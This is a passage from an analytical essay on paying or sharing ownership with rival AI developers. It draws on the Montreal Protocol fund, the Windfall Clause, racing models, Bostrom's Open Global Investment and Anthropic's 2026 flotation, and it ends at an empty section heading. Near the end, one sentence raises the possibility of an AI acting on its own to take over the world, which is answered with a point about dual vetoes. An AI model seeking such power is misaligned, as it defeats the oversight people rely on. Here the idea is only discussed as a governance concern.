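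The large unspent balance suggests that the Fund was not simply short of cash. *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, says the United States had argued at the previous year's meeting that the last replenishment was too high and that the Executive Committee would probably approve little more than half of it. Still, a country that had irreversibly given something up in return for this income would at least have reason to worry about a two-fifths gap.

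The Fund's costs continue partly because the first replacements for CFCs caused problems of their own. Many factories switched to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs do, or to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but warm the climate. The Fund now pays countries to give up HCFCs and cut back HFCs. India's concern in 1990 about adopting chemicals that would be used for only a few decades proved justified.

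### Equal votes for donors and recipients

The Executive Committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. It decides which projects qualify and how to divide the budget. The two groups choose their own members and take turns providing the chair. China had a seat in 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund, and India was among the members that governments endorsed in UNEP's *Decision XXXV/23* (2023).

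The committee tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority within each group. When all seven donors and seven recipients vote, a decision needs at least ten votes, including at least four from each group. Any four members of one group can therefore block a decision, as can any five members of the whole committee.

According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, this double-majority rule stops either donors or recipients from dominating the Fund. Votes also don't depend on contributions, unlike under the weighted voting of some joint enterprises. The United States paid a quarter of the budget but had one vote on the first committee. The full meeting of the treaty's members uses the same double majority to decide the Fund's overall budget, and a country must agree to any grant it receives.

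Members have rarely needed to vote. When two countries competed for a seat on a different committee in July 2026, UNEP recorded a warning that a vote would be the first time the treaty's members had failed to reach consensus in its 40-year history. The ability to block decisions may still have shaped what they agreed on. Pfluger argues that having a vote on the money gave developing countries a real sense of power and protected them from financial control by the donors. He adds that the Fund treated the grants as compensation for a problem the recipients had not caused, which made the grants easier to defend at home.

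The recipients gained much less control over the technology. Under the 1990 text, governments were to take "every practicable step" to pass on the best substitutes on fair terms, but private companies owned the patents. One leading Indian business group found that foreign manufacturers would share their knowledge only in return for majority stakes in Indian companies, according to India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money*. The recipients' half of the votes on the Executive Committee did not let them force a chemical company to sell. India gained a say over the subsidy, but its original fear of dependence partly remained.

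### How much of the success was due to the money

The treaty's members also threatened to restrict trade with countries outside it. From 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs from these countries, and from 1993 stop exporting CFCs to them. Bans on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, were to follow. By the time of the London meeting, the treaty's 60 members accounted for more than 90% of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, so a country that stayed out risked losing most of its suppliers and customers.

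The order of events suggests that the money mattered. The 1987 text already included the ten-year delay and the threat of trade bans, but India and China still refused to join. They changed their minds after the London meeting added the Fund and the promises about technology. Pfluger concludes that without these additions, both countries would probably have ignored the ozone problem, at least in the short term.

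But between 1987 and 1992, the scientific evidence also became stronger, the trade bans came closer, and each new member made the bans more costly to countries outside the protocol. India joined about six months before the export ban began. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's decision both to the shrinking number of countries it could trade with and to the promised payments. The payments may not have been enough without the threat of trade bans.

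Substitutes were also fairly easy to develop. The American company DuPont and other producers had complained that finding them would be unrealistic and expensive, but they developed them within a few years. People who bought refrigerators did not care which coolant was inside. Developing countries saw the substitutes less favourably, and Down To Earth's *Widening the gap* complained that they were costly and that the Fund and the treaty had not done enough about it. Still, a country that gave up CFCs could keep making refrigerators.

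In his 2003 book on environmental treaties, as Pfluger summarises it, the economist Scott Barrett argues that payments can promote cooperation only when the two sides' positions are sufficiently asymmetric, and that they will probably work only alongside effective threats such as trade sanctions. The ozone treaty met both conditions. Rich countries cared far more about the ozone layer than about the cost of the Fund, while India and China cared far more about growth than about CFCs themselves.

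Barrett is cautious about repeating the method elsewhere. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He prefers separate agreements on individual gases. In a 2024 Project Syndicate article, he and his co-authors again recommend narrow, binding agreements on the Montreal model, enforced with trade measures.

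### Factories that made more waste in order to destroy it

A separate scheme showed how badly paying companies to stop polluting can go wrong. Factories that make HCFC-22, a common coolant, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying this gas. Companies and governments in rich countries bought the credits to meet their climate targets.

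Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, and the scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A factory that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 might produce 300 tonnes of HFC-23, and destroying it would earn 3.51 million credits. At €10 each, those credits would be worth about €35 million, which could be more than the HCFC-22 was worth. Destroying the HFC-23 cost well under €1 per credit.

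The scheme's designers had foreseen this danger, so they admitted only factories that were already operating in the early 2000s and limited how much output and waste could earn credits. But factories could still gain by producing up to the limits. In 2010, the campaign group CDM Watch drew attention to factories whose output seemed to depend on whether they could earn credits. At least one produced less HFC-23 per tonne of coolant while it could not earn credits, then more once it could. The European Union, the main market for the credits, barred them from 2013.

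Payment may also have made it harder for governments to ask for the same work for free. Global HFC-23 emissions reached a record in 2018, according to measurements published in 2020, although reports from China and India implied a steep fall. EIA reports that emissions have since declined but remain well above what countries declare.

The Multilateral Fund now also pays to reduce HFC-23, but it covers only the cost of the work. The panel estimated that this work, plus some planning for cuts in HFC production, would cost just under $12 million over three years in the few countries it expected to need help. That is about a third of what the single factory in the example above could earn from carbon credits in one year.

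An AI payout could create the same incentive to build a programme in order to be paid to stop it, as Justen warned. A state with a better chance of winning needs a larger payout, so a state that expected an offer could raise its price by building data centres and hiring researchers first. States with no serious programme might start one.

A cut-off date would help, as it did for the Fund. The leader could promise to compensate only programmes that existed before the negotiations began, based on their size at that date. But the leader might find this rule hard to keep, because if a new programme became dangerous enough, the leader would want to pay it to stop too, and everyone would know that. The Fund faced far less pressure to make an exception for a refrigerator factory built after 1995.

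### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

Even when a government accepts payment to phase out a chemical, companies may find it profitable to return to it. In 2018, American government scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production for years. Measurements from South Korea and Japan later traced around half of the increase, and perhaps more, to eastern China. EIA investigators found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

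The Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. No evidence showed that the Chinese government had organised the new production, and emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. The episode is partly a success for the treaty. But scientists took about six years to report the increase, and they could do so only because the gas escaped into the air and stayed there.

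A secret AI programme would leave no such chemical trace, though its data centres would need a lot of chips and electricity. A six-year delay would also matter far more, because a rival that trained advanced models in secret for that long might win the race, while some extra CFC-11 only slightly slows the recovery of the ozone layer. Governments still find it hard to agree on monitoring even for the ozone layer. The Kigali meeting discussed new measuring stations but did not decide on them.

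### How far the model fits AI

Donors could estimate the cost of giving up CFCs before they promised to pay it. The preamble the members adopted in London called the amount of money needed "predictable". One could calculate the cost of closing an AI laboratory in the same way, by adding up cancelled contracts, idle data centres and redundancy pay, but the total would leave out most of what the trailing party gives up, which is its chance of winning and its protection against whoever wins. Nobody can put a reliable price on either, and two governments would probably disagree widely about what they are worth.

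Giving up CFCs did not make a country easier to attack. China and India lost no weapons or means of gathering intelligence, and relative gains hardly mattered because better refrigerators did not make a neighbour a military threat. India did fear depending on others for substitutes, but its own companies could eventually learn to make them. The equivalent in an AI deal would be to give the trailing party its own copy of the leader's model, or the means to build one. That would mean sharing power, which a leader who offers money usually hopes to avoid.

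The ozone treaty also required every country to phase out CFCs eventually. Rich countries did so about ten years earlier than the countries they paid. India's complaint about discrimination would have been much harder to answer if the donors had planned to go on making CFCs forever. In most proposals for an AI payout, the leader continues developing AI and only its rivals stop. An agreement under which the United States and China both stopped at the same level of capability would be closer to the Montreal model, though neither would have a winner's profits to share.

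Barrett's condition about asymmetry also may not hold for AI. The Fund's donors and recipients could make a deal because they wanted different things, but two leading AI powers may both want to be ahead, or at least not behind. A threat would not work as it did for CFCs either. The trade bans hurt countries outside the treaty more as more countries joined, whereas a contest between two large economies has few outsiders whose decision to join would put pressure on the other side.

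The Fund's method is better suited to safety measures that have a price. A leader could pay a trailing developer's agreed incremental costs for protecting its model weights from theft, testing its models for dangerous abilities, or installing equipment that lets inspectors check how it uses its chips. A committee with equal representation for both sides could decide which costs qualified. These payments would make precautions cheaper for developers who are still racing, though they would not persuade a close rival to stop. Developers would also have little reason to exaggerate their programmes, because the money would cover only completed work that inspectors had checked.

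## The Windfall Clause: a promise to give away extreme AI profits

A company that signed a Windfall Clause would commit, years in advance, to give away part of its profits if AI made it richer than almost any company in history. The governments that paid into the Multilateral Fund knew roughly what they were buying and what it would cost, but the company would know neither. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed the idea mainly to spread the wealth from AI and cushion people who lose their jobs to it. Recipients would get money but no say over the technology, which makes this one of the purest proposals for sharing wealth without sharing control.

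### What a signatory would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues describe a windfall as annual pre-tax profits of at least about 1% of world output. Their illustrative scale works like income-tax bands. The table applies it to a company that earns 2% of world output, assuming that output is $120 trillion a year, roughly its present level.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate owed within the band | Company's profits in the band | Payment |
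|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $2,400 billion | $250.8 billion |

The company gives away just over 10% of its profits and keeps more than $2.1 trillion before tax. In 2018, Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second band. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the third.

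*The Windfall Clause* argues that signing would be cheap because a windfall is unlikely and far off. In its example, a company has a 1% chance of earning so much by 2060 that it owes $488 billion every year from then on. Discounted at 10% a year, that promise costs about $649 million today, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers and win public goodwill, and governments might be less inclined to seize its profits. A loose precedent is Union Minière, which had made a fortune mining uranium in the Belgian Congo for the atomic bomb. In 1946, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare because it feared nationalisation. The governor declined, not wanting to draw attention to the size of the profits.

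Signing is no longer cheap once a windfall looks close. If the same company had a 10% chance of starting those payments in five years, the same method would put the cost at about $288 billion. The higher cost would also weaken the legal case for signing. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, should judge the gift by its expected cost when the directors agreed to it, a standard that protects a cheap promise much better than an expensive one.

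### How a pledge could make a race safer

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, in which enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. The paper introduced two more numbers, the share of the prize that the winner gives away (here called t) and how much firms dislike the causes that receive the money (here called d). At d = 0, a firm values a donation as highly as winning the money itself, and at d = 1 it finds the donation no better than a disaster.

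If the AI is safe, the winner receives 1 − td and each loser receives (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d). Both sides value the donated part equally, so the gap between them shrinks from e to (1 − t)e. Measured against what the winner now receives, the effective enmity is

e × (1 − t) / (1 − td)

The next table uses the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, and shows the effect of pledges of different sizes if the firms mostly approved of the causes (d = 0.2).

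| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety level | Value of the race to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 38% | 0.35 |
| 79% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.84 |

The leader does best by giving away nearly four-fifths of the prize, because it would otherwise face a 75% chance of disaster and because it likes the causes that receive the money.

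A 10% pledge, about what O'Keefe and colleagues' scale would require of a company earning 2% of world output, hardly improves safety. That isn't surprising, since they designed the scale partly to keep signatories competitive, but a clause meant to make a race safer would have to be far more generous. The model also assumes that the winner can divide the whole prize. If 60% of the prize is control over the technology, a winner that gives away every dollar has pledged only 40% of it, and the chance of disaster is still 62%.

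Bova and colleagues found that firms would often gain by signing, and more often in more dangerous races. When the firms know who is ahead, a pledge that guarantees full safety benefits the leader if d is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is the safety level without a pledge. In the example that limit is 0.8, so the leader would sign even if it rather disliked the causes. Firms that sign before they know who is ahead would rarely want to scrap the clause later, although the leader would want to weaken it.

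To stop firms from benefiting without signing, the clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined. This makes signing safe, but it also lets one firm block the clause by refusing to sign. The result also assumes a single winner, a disaster that hurts all firms equally, and a promise that everyone believes. Bova and colleagues leave to future research races with several winners and clauses that work across borders with competitors other than firms. A race between American and Chinese developers, backed by their governments, could involve all of these complications.

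### Investors and courts

A signatory offers investors a smaller share of any windfall, so they may prefer rivals that haven't signed. The more public-spirited company could then lose the race for lack of money. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the recipients in non-voting shares and giving new investors shares with a prior claim on the windfall. But a company that raised most of its money after signing could owe the recipients very little. Bova and colleagues' rule, that everyone must sign first, deals with the problem better if everyone can be persuaded.

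Enforcement may be harder. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company rich enough to owe a windfall might also be powerful enough to defeat lawsuits or bribe officials. It might also avoid paying by selling its most promising model to a buyer not bound by the clause before the windfall arrives. The recipients would then have to prove what they had lost, and a judge may dismiss as speculation the claim that the company was about to earn 1% of world output. English courts also generally won't order someone to carry out a promise for which they received nothing in return, and the clause is essentially a promise of a gift. *England & Wales & Windfalls* concludes that English and Delaware law are similar but differ in several ways that could make the clause hard to enforce in Britain.

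Lawyers call this a remedies problem, meaning that the promise may be legally binding but the court has no adequate way to remedy a breach. If the company in the first table thinks there is only a 40% chance that a court will make it pay the full $251 billion, it can expect breaking its promise to cost about $100 billion on average, plus legal fees.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that selling the model would not help, because the sale price would itself count as profit. That is true if the buyer pays the full value, but it is less reassuring if the market still undervalues the model and the sellers are paid in the buyer's shares.

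They also suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the recipients' legal costs, and giving the recipients an ownership stake. Another suggestion is to give the recipients access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. This access would be a small form of power-sharing, which the company would have to grant just to make its promise of money believable.

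### Choosing the recipients is a form of control

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023) argues that the clause might make winning more attractive. Without it, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company can claim 10% of the profits. If the company gives away half its profits, the executive's own share falls to 5%, but the executive may get to direct the donated 50% to chosen causes. Larks points out that very rich people often have political aims, and that charitable money can serve those aims almost as well as personal money. Losing to such a person would be worse than losing to a company with millions of ordinary shareholders.

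Bova and colleagues' model can represent this objection if the winner and the loser value the causes differently. Suppose the winner values its chosen causes as highly as cash, while the loser dislikes them as much as it dislikes the winner. The effective enmity then stays at 0.8 however much the winner gives away. If the loser instead considers the causes as bad as a disaster, pledging half the prize raises the effective enmity to 0.9 and lowers the leader's safety level from 25% to 22%.

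One answer is to put the money in a trust that the company does not run. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch several such arrangements and suggest electing some of the people who distribute the money, but they also propose giving companies some influence over the spending as a reason to sign. Larks doubts that a trust would remove the problem, because managers would have a lot of freedom in how they set it up. Larks would prefer that all firms name the same recipients in advance.

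Even with a fixed formula, whoever writes it decides how much each country gets. If the $251 billion were split equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, China would receive about $1.3 billion. If it were split equally among all people, those in China would receive about $42 billion in total. A trailing state would therefore want a vote on the formula, much as India and China had votes on the Multilateral Fund's committee.

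### What the clause would do for a rival

A losing laboratory would receive no share of its own, since the money is for humanity at large. It would still depend on the winner's models and have no influence over what the winner built next. The clause might partly address the laboratory's fear about values if that fear was mainly about how the winner would spend its fortune, and if both had agreed on which causes to fund. The clause would not affect the values that the winner trained into its AI.

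For a rival state, the payment would be tiny compared with the loss. Even the more generous formula would give China well under 1% of its annual output, while an American company kept over $2.1 trillion and the model that produced it. The payment would not make China safer from attack or its access to the technology more secure. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a private contract cannot override taxation, so the American government could tax the profits before they were shared. It might also forbid payments to a hostile country.

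The Windfall Clause report acknowledges that it largely avoids the question of who should control advanced AI and concentrates on who should benefit from it. The clause is better suited to compensating someone like the girl in Azerbaijan in Bostrom and colleagues' example, though her equal share of the $251 billion would be only about $30 a year. The winner pays regardless of what its rivals have done, so the clause gives them no reason to stop racing.

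### Wealth funds proposed in 2025 and 2026

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. In 2023, Larks knew of none that had set up a legally binding trust for the purpose. Recent proposals mostly involve company shares, which would give the public a stake without waiting for a windfall.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, first published in April 2026, proposes, among other policies, a Public Wealth Fund for every citizen, including people with no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the American government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the offer at between 1% and 5% and reports that the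 company had been discussing it with White House officials for more than a year. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Such insurance would be a more immediate version of the political protection that O’Keefe and colleagues offered signatories.

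In Britain, which is well behind in the AI race, MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund to help build AI and share the wealth from it (Byrne, 2026, *A Piece of the Machine*).

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026 with a bill to take half the stock of America's leading AI companies for a public fund through a one-time tax. It would apply to companies with annual AI sales above $200 million. Sanders values the fund at about $7 trillion, so a 5% yearly dividend would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69% favoured making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund.

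These are national funds, so they would do little for a foreign rival. An American fund could even widen the gap by giving Americans a larger stake in the leader's success. But Sanders did not think money was enough even for Americans. Under his bill, a seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to block company decisions it considered harmful to the public, as his office explains in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

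## Shares in the winning company: Open Global Investment and Anthropic's flotation

The commission in Sanders's bill would get its power to block decisions from the votes that ordinary shares carry. A share can therefore give its holder some control as well as money, unlike a cash payment or a Windfall Clause. Under Open Global Investment, which Bostrom proposed in 2025, people and governments worldwide, including the host country's rivals, could buy shares in the leading AI company.

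In Bostrom's main example, an American company called AGI Corp lists its shares on a stock exchange. Foreign governments may buy them, perhaps up to 20% per country. The American government helps the company build a big lead, for instance by subsidising it and limiting competitors' access to chips. In another version, several companies compete, much as they do now. Bostrom doesn't favour either version. He thinks the industry already roughly resembles his model, so he also presents the model as a reason not to nationalise AI development.

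The American government would keep its power to regulate. It could ban an unsafe product or halt work on more advanced models until the company met certain standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

### A fifth of the profits and 2% of the votes

Bostrom suggests three classes of share, all with a claim on profits. A class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to a set of rules for responsible AI. The company's founders and other key parties might also receive class C shares.

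Suppose AGI Corp has 900 million class A shares, 90 million class B shares and 10 million class C shares. That makes a billion shares with 11.8 billion votes. A rival state buys 200 million shares, the most the 20% limit allows.

| What the state buys | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million class A | 20% | 1.7% |
| 110 million class A and all 90 million class B | 20% | 8.6% |
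| 195 million class A and 5 million class C | 20% | 44% |

The state's income is the same in every row, but swapping 5 million class A shares for class C shares raises its influence from almost nothing to nearly half the votes. A leader could therefore give away a lot of control with very little of the profit, or sell a fifth of the profits and keep nearly all the control. Bostrom mentions that Washington might use the right to buy class C shares to persuade other countries to restrict exports of chip-making equipment to its rivals. The rivals themselves would probably get the terms in the first row.

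The American government would also gain through tax, without buying any shares. If AGI Corp made a profit of $100 billion, federal corporation tax at 21% would take $21 billion. If the company then paid out the remaining $79 billion, the state with 20% of the shares would receive $15.8 billion.

### Protecting foreign shareholders from the host government

Foreign shareholders would need the American government to keep its promises even after AGI Corp had become enormously valuable. This is a commitment problem, and Bostrom suggests several ways to make the promises harder to break. American leaders could repeat them regularly and write them into laws and treaties. AGI Corp could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign companies. It could also put many of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if Washington broke its promises.

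His most radical suggestion is a remote switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If six countries held keys and the data centres needed three messages, any three countries could stop sending without effect. If a fourth also stopped, the data centres would shut down until the countries were satisfied that Washington was respecting their rights.

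A key of this kind is a shared veto. It would probably reassure a nervous rival more than dividends would, and a country could hold such a key without owning much stock. So the strongest form of Open Global Investment involves sharing power as well as investing.

These protections could make AI less safe. A government that can seize a data centre in retaliation can also run the models inside, and Bostrom suggests keeping some model weights abroad. He would spread the data centres only as far as security allows, which may not be very far for the most dangerous models.

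### Why shares might calm a race

Bostrom's main argument is that courts and investors have long experience of property law, whereas an international AI agency would need new, untested rules that might take years to negotiate. He also expects wide ownership to give the company defenders, because shareholders would lose money if the American government took it over or a rival government sabotaged it. These shareholders would include American politicians and investors as well as members of the rival country's elite. The rival elite may be hard to recruit, since a government that saw AI as a matter of survival could forbid its officials to own the shares.

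He adds that the plan is more realistic than the alternatives. AI companies and their investors would prefer it to nationalisation, and governments would not have to fund a huge public project.

Bostrom also argues that the plan is fairer than an American government project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people. If they owned all of a national project in equal shares, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the figure for world stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal but less so than the national project.

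He applies this comparison to influence as well as money, but it doesn't work for influence if some shares have 1,000 votes each. In the example above, the class C shares have 85% of the votes. If a handful of people held them, and the other investors' votes were as unequal as stock ownership generally, the coefficient for votes would be about 0.99. Shareholding would then spread profits more widely than an American government project would, but concentrate control more. The coefficient also measures inequality between people, not countries, so it can't show whether China, for example, would have any say.

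Rivals with a large stake might still keep their own programmes, since the host country could refuse to sell them its AI or change the laws that protected their shares. Bostrom accepts that share ownership is "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals give up. But he argues that they would have even more reason to race against a secret government project, or against a private company whose shares they could not buy. He also concedes that China might be more willing to close its programme for a jointly run organisation than for an American company, even one it could invest in on equal terms.

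The earlier calculations of enmity support the same conclusion. They show that even a state with a 20% chance of winning would stop racing only if a payout covered at least 27% of its material loss. If a fifth of the profits made up for a fifth of that loss, a stake at Bostrom's limit would be too small. The real compensation would be smaller still, because the state has to pay for the shares. The state would also keep the shares whether or not it stopped racing, so they might make the race gentler without ending it.

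### Objections to the scheme, and Bostrom's replies

When Bostrom published the paper for discussion, one critic objected that under President Trump the American government could not credibly guarantee anything, so foreign governments would never accept the scheme. Bostrom replied that this was an overstatement, because international investors still wanted American assets and the interest rate on 30-year American government bonds was not especially high by historical standards. If people no longer trusted the government's other promises but still trusted its financial ones, that would be a reason to base a deal on property. The critic answered that he owned American assets himself, but only because avoiding them would be costly in the short term.

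This exchange leaves out how much more valuable AGI Corp might be than anything foreigners now own in America. A government that reliably pays interest on its bonds might still seize a company that could give it a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's paper does acknowledge that a company with enormous profits and few employees would be a tempting political target.

Another critic had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, because they did not want to encourage another AI laboratory. This critic thought it unfair to give founders and early investors a huge fortune, or extra influence over the future, for work that had put everyone else at risk. Bostrom replied that society should be slow to confiscate wealth that people had earned under the existing rules. He said governments could still tax it, for example by adding 10 percentage points to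 the tax on incomes above $1 trillion. A rate near 100% would be incompatible with his model.

Other readers asked what would stop the company, or an AI acting on its own, from trying to take over the world. Bostrom answered that either the company or the host government could veto a dangerous project, whereas a government project is subject to only one veto. The second veto is an advantage for safety, but a trailing state would hold neither veto unless it also had one of the cryptographic keys or enough high-vote shares.

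One reader asked whether the model could work with a Chinese company, since Chinese courts protect investors less reliably. Bostrom said that this made a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. His reply suggests that a Chinese front-runner would find it harder than an American one to buy off its rival with shares. Critics also argued that the plan treats AI mainly as a problem of distributing wealth, when the greater danger is that one group gains unchecked power. Bostrom describes the plan as an arrangement for the years before full superintelligence, so it isn't meant to settle who holds power after that.

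### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. AsiaOne reported in *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) that this price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and that the sale was the largest stock-market debut on record. According to Anthropic (2026), the public sale eventually came to $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, for a total of $119.5 billion.

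Anthropic already had several share classes that separate profits from votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the four in this table.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
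| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan for another class of shares, class E, which would go to employees and break ties on some issues.

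The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial claim on the company. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), it elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. The trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms. The four in office at the flotation were the head of a health charity, the head of an American national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a physicist in a group that advises the American government on national security. They may well guard the technology carefully, but a Chinese shareholder would have little reason to see them as neutral.

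The founders' share outvotes all the class A shares combined, so it decides who gets the other three seats. Ordinary shareholders decide the outcome only if the founders cannot reach a majority, in which case the founders' share is voted in the same proportions as the public's votes. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Even then, the trust would still elect most of the board.

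The founders have kept their control separate from their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million class A shares. The pledges are worth roughly $112 billion at the offer price. The founders could give away even 98% of their shares without losing their say over the controlling vote. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund, in class N shares. Neither the pledges nor the fund gives recipients any control over Anthropic.

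### What a foreign investor obtained

A foreigner who bought class A shares obtained a claim on future profits and could sell it at any time. The claim's value could change quickly, as when the shares fell 8.5%, from $97.17 at the close of their first day to $88.91 at the close of their second. If a state accepted shares as compensation for abandoning its AI programme, the value of that compensation would depend on the leader's share price.

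The foreign buyer also got votes, but Anthropic warned in its filing that class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. A fund that owned a fifth of all class A shares would have about 10% of the general vote, and the founders could always outvote it. The fund would have no copy of the model, no guaranteed access to it and no veto over what Anthropic built next.

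The seven technology companies paid $83 a share for stock without votes, the same price the public paid for stock with them, which suggests that investors didn't think the votes were worth anything. The comparison is imperfect because a nonvoting class N share becomes a voting class A share when its owner sells it to an unconnected buyer. Still, investors who mainly wanted a return seem to have accepted having no control, and a state worried about its security would probably value these votes just as little.

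Some of Anthropic's business partners get their influence from contracts, not from their shares. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither has general votes. Zinner describes suppliers' contracts that set the conditions for further financing and the consequences if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent, though he notes that these rights don't prove any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Still, a country that supplied chips or hosted essential data centres might gain more bargaining power that way than by buying shares.

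Public companies must also disclose more about themselves, and Bostrom lists this as a drawback of flotation because competitors may learn sensitive information. Anthropic has disclosed commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A trailing state can learn from this how quickly the leader plans to grow, without owning any shares. The information could make a race more dangerous if Armstrong and colleagues are right that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

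Buying new shares also sends money to the leading company, whereas a payout would take money from it. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its two sales and to spend some of it on compute, so a rival state that bought these shares would help pay for the leader's next models. The state could avoid this by buying from existing shareholders, who would receive the money instead, but strong demand might still raise the share price and make it easier for Anthropic to raise money later.

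### Foreign states as shareholders

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a government body that reviews foreign investments that might threaten national security. Bostrom explains that it can block a foreign buyer from taking control of a company, and sometimes even from buying a large minority stake. It can also approve an investment on conditions, such as a limit on foreign ownership or restrictions on the investor's votes and access to information.

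A rival government would therefore need Washington's cooperation to buy 20% of AGI Corp, and Bostrom accepts that countries under sanctions or with strained relations might need special waivers. Even if CFIUS approved the purchase, it might let the investor keep its dividends but remove the rights that would give it influence over the company.

Friendly states have found it much easier to invest. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic in three funding rounds from September 2025 to May 2026. At the offer price, its stake was worth about $15 billion, or around 1% of the company, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026). GIC had more than tripled its money in just over a year and said it would remain an investor. That is a large return for a small country, but a 1% stake would give Singapore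 very little influence even if all its shares had votes.

Qatar's state fund increased its investment in Anthropic during the $65 billion round announced in May, Zawya reported in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, gained about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake, according to Varghese (2026) in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reports that MGX raised nearly $50 billion for a fund that was already investing in Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and xAI, as well as in chips and data centres.

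An investor with stakes in several leading companies has less reason to care which of them wins, as Bostrom's argument implies. But Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have good relations with Washington, and none was likely to overtake the American companies. Their investments are therefore weak evidence of whether shares would persuade China to slow down.

The United Arab Emirates is the most useful case, because Dennis and colleagues listed it among the countries with companies trying to reach the frontier. Its investors have made billions from American AI, but they have also paid for data centres. Owning part of the leading companies has not stopped the country from wanting some of the means to build AI itself.

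## Money and control in the sale of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

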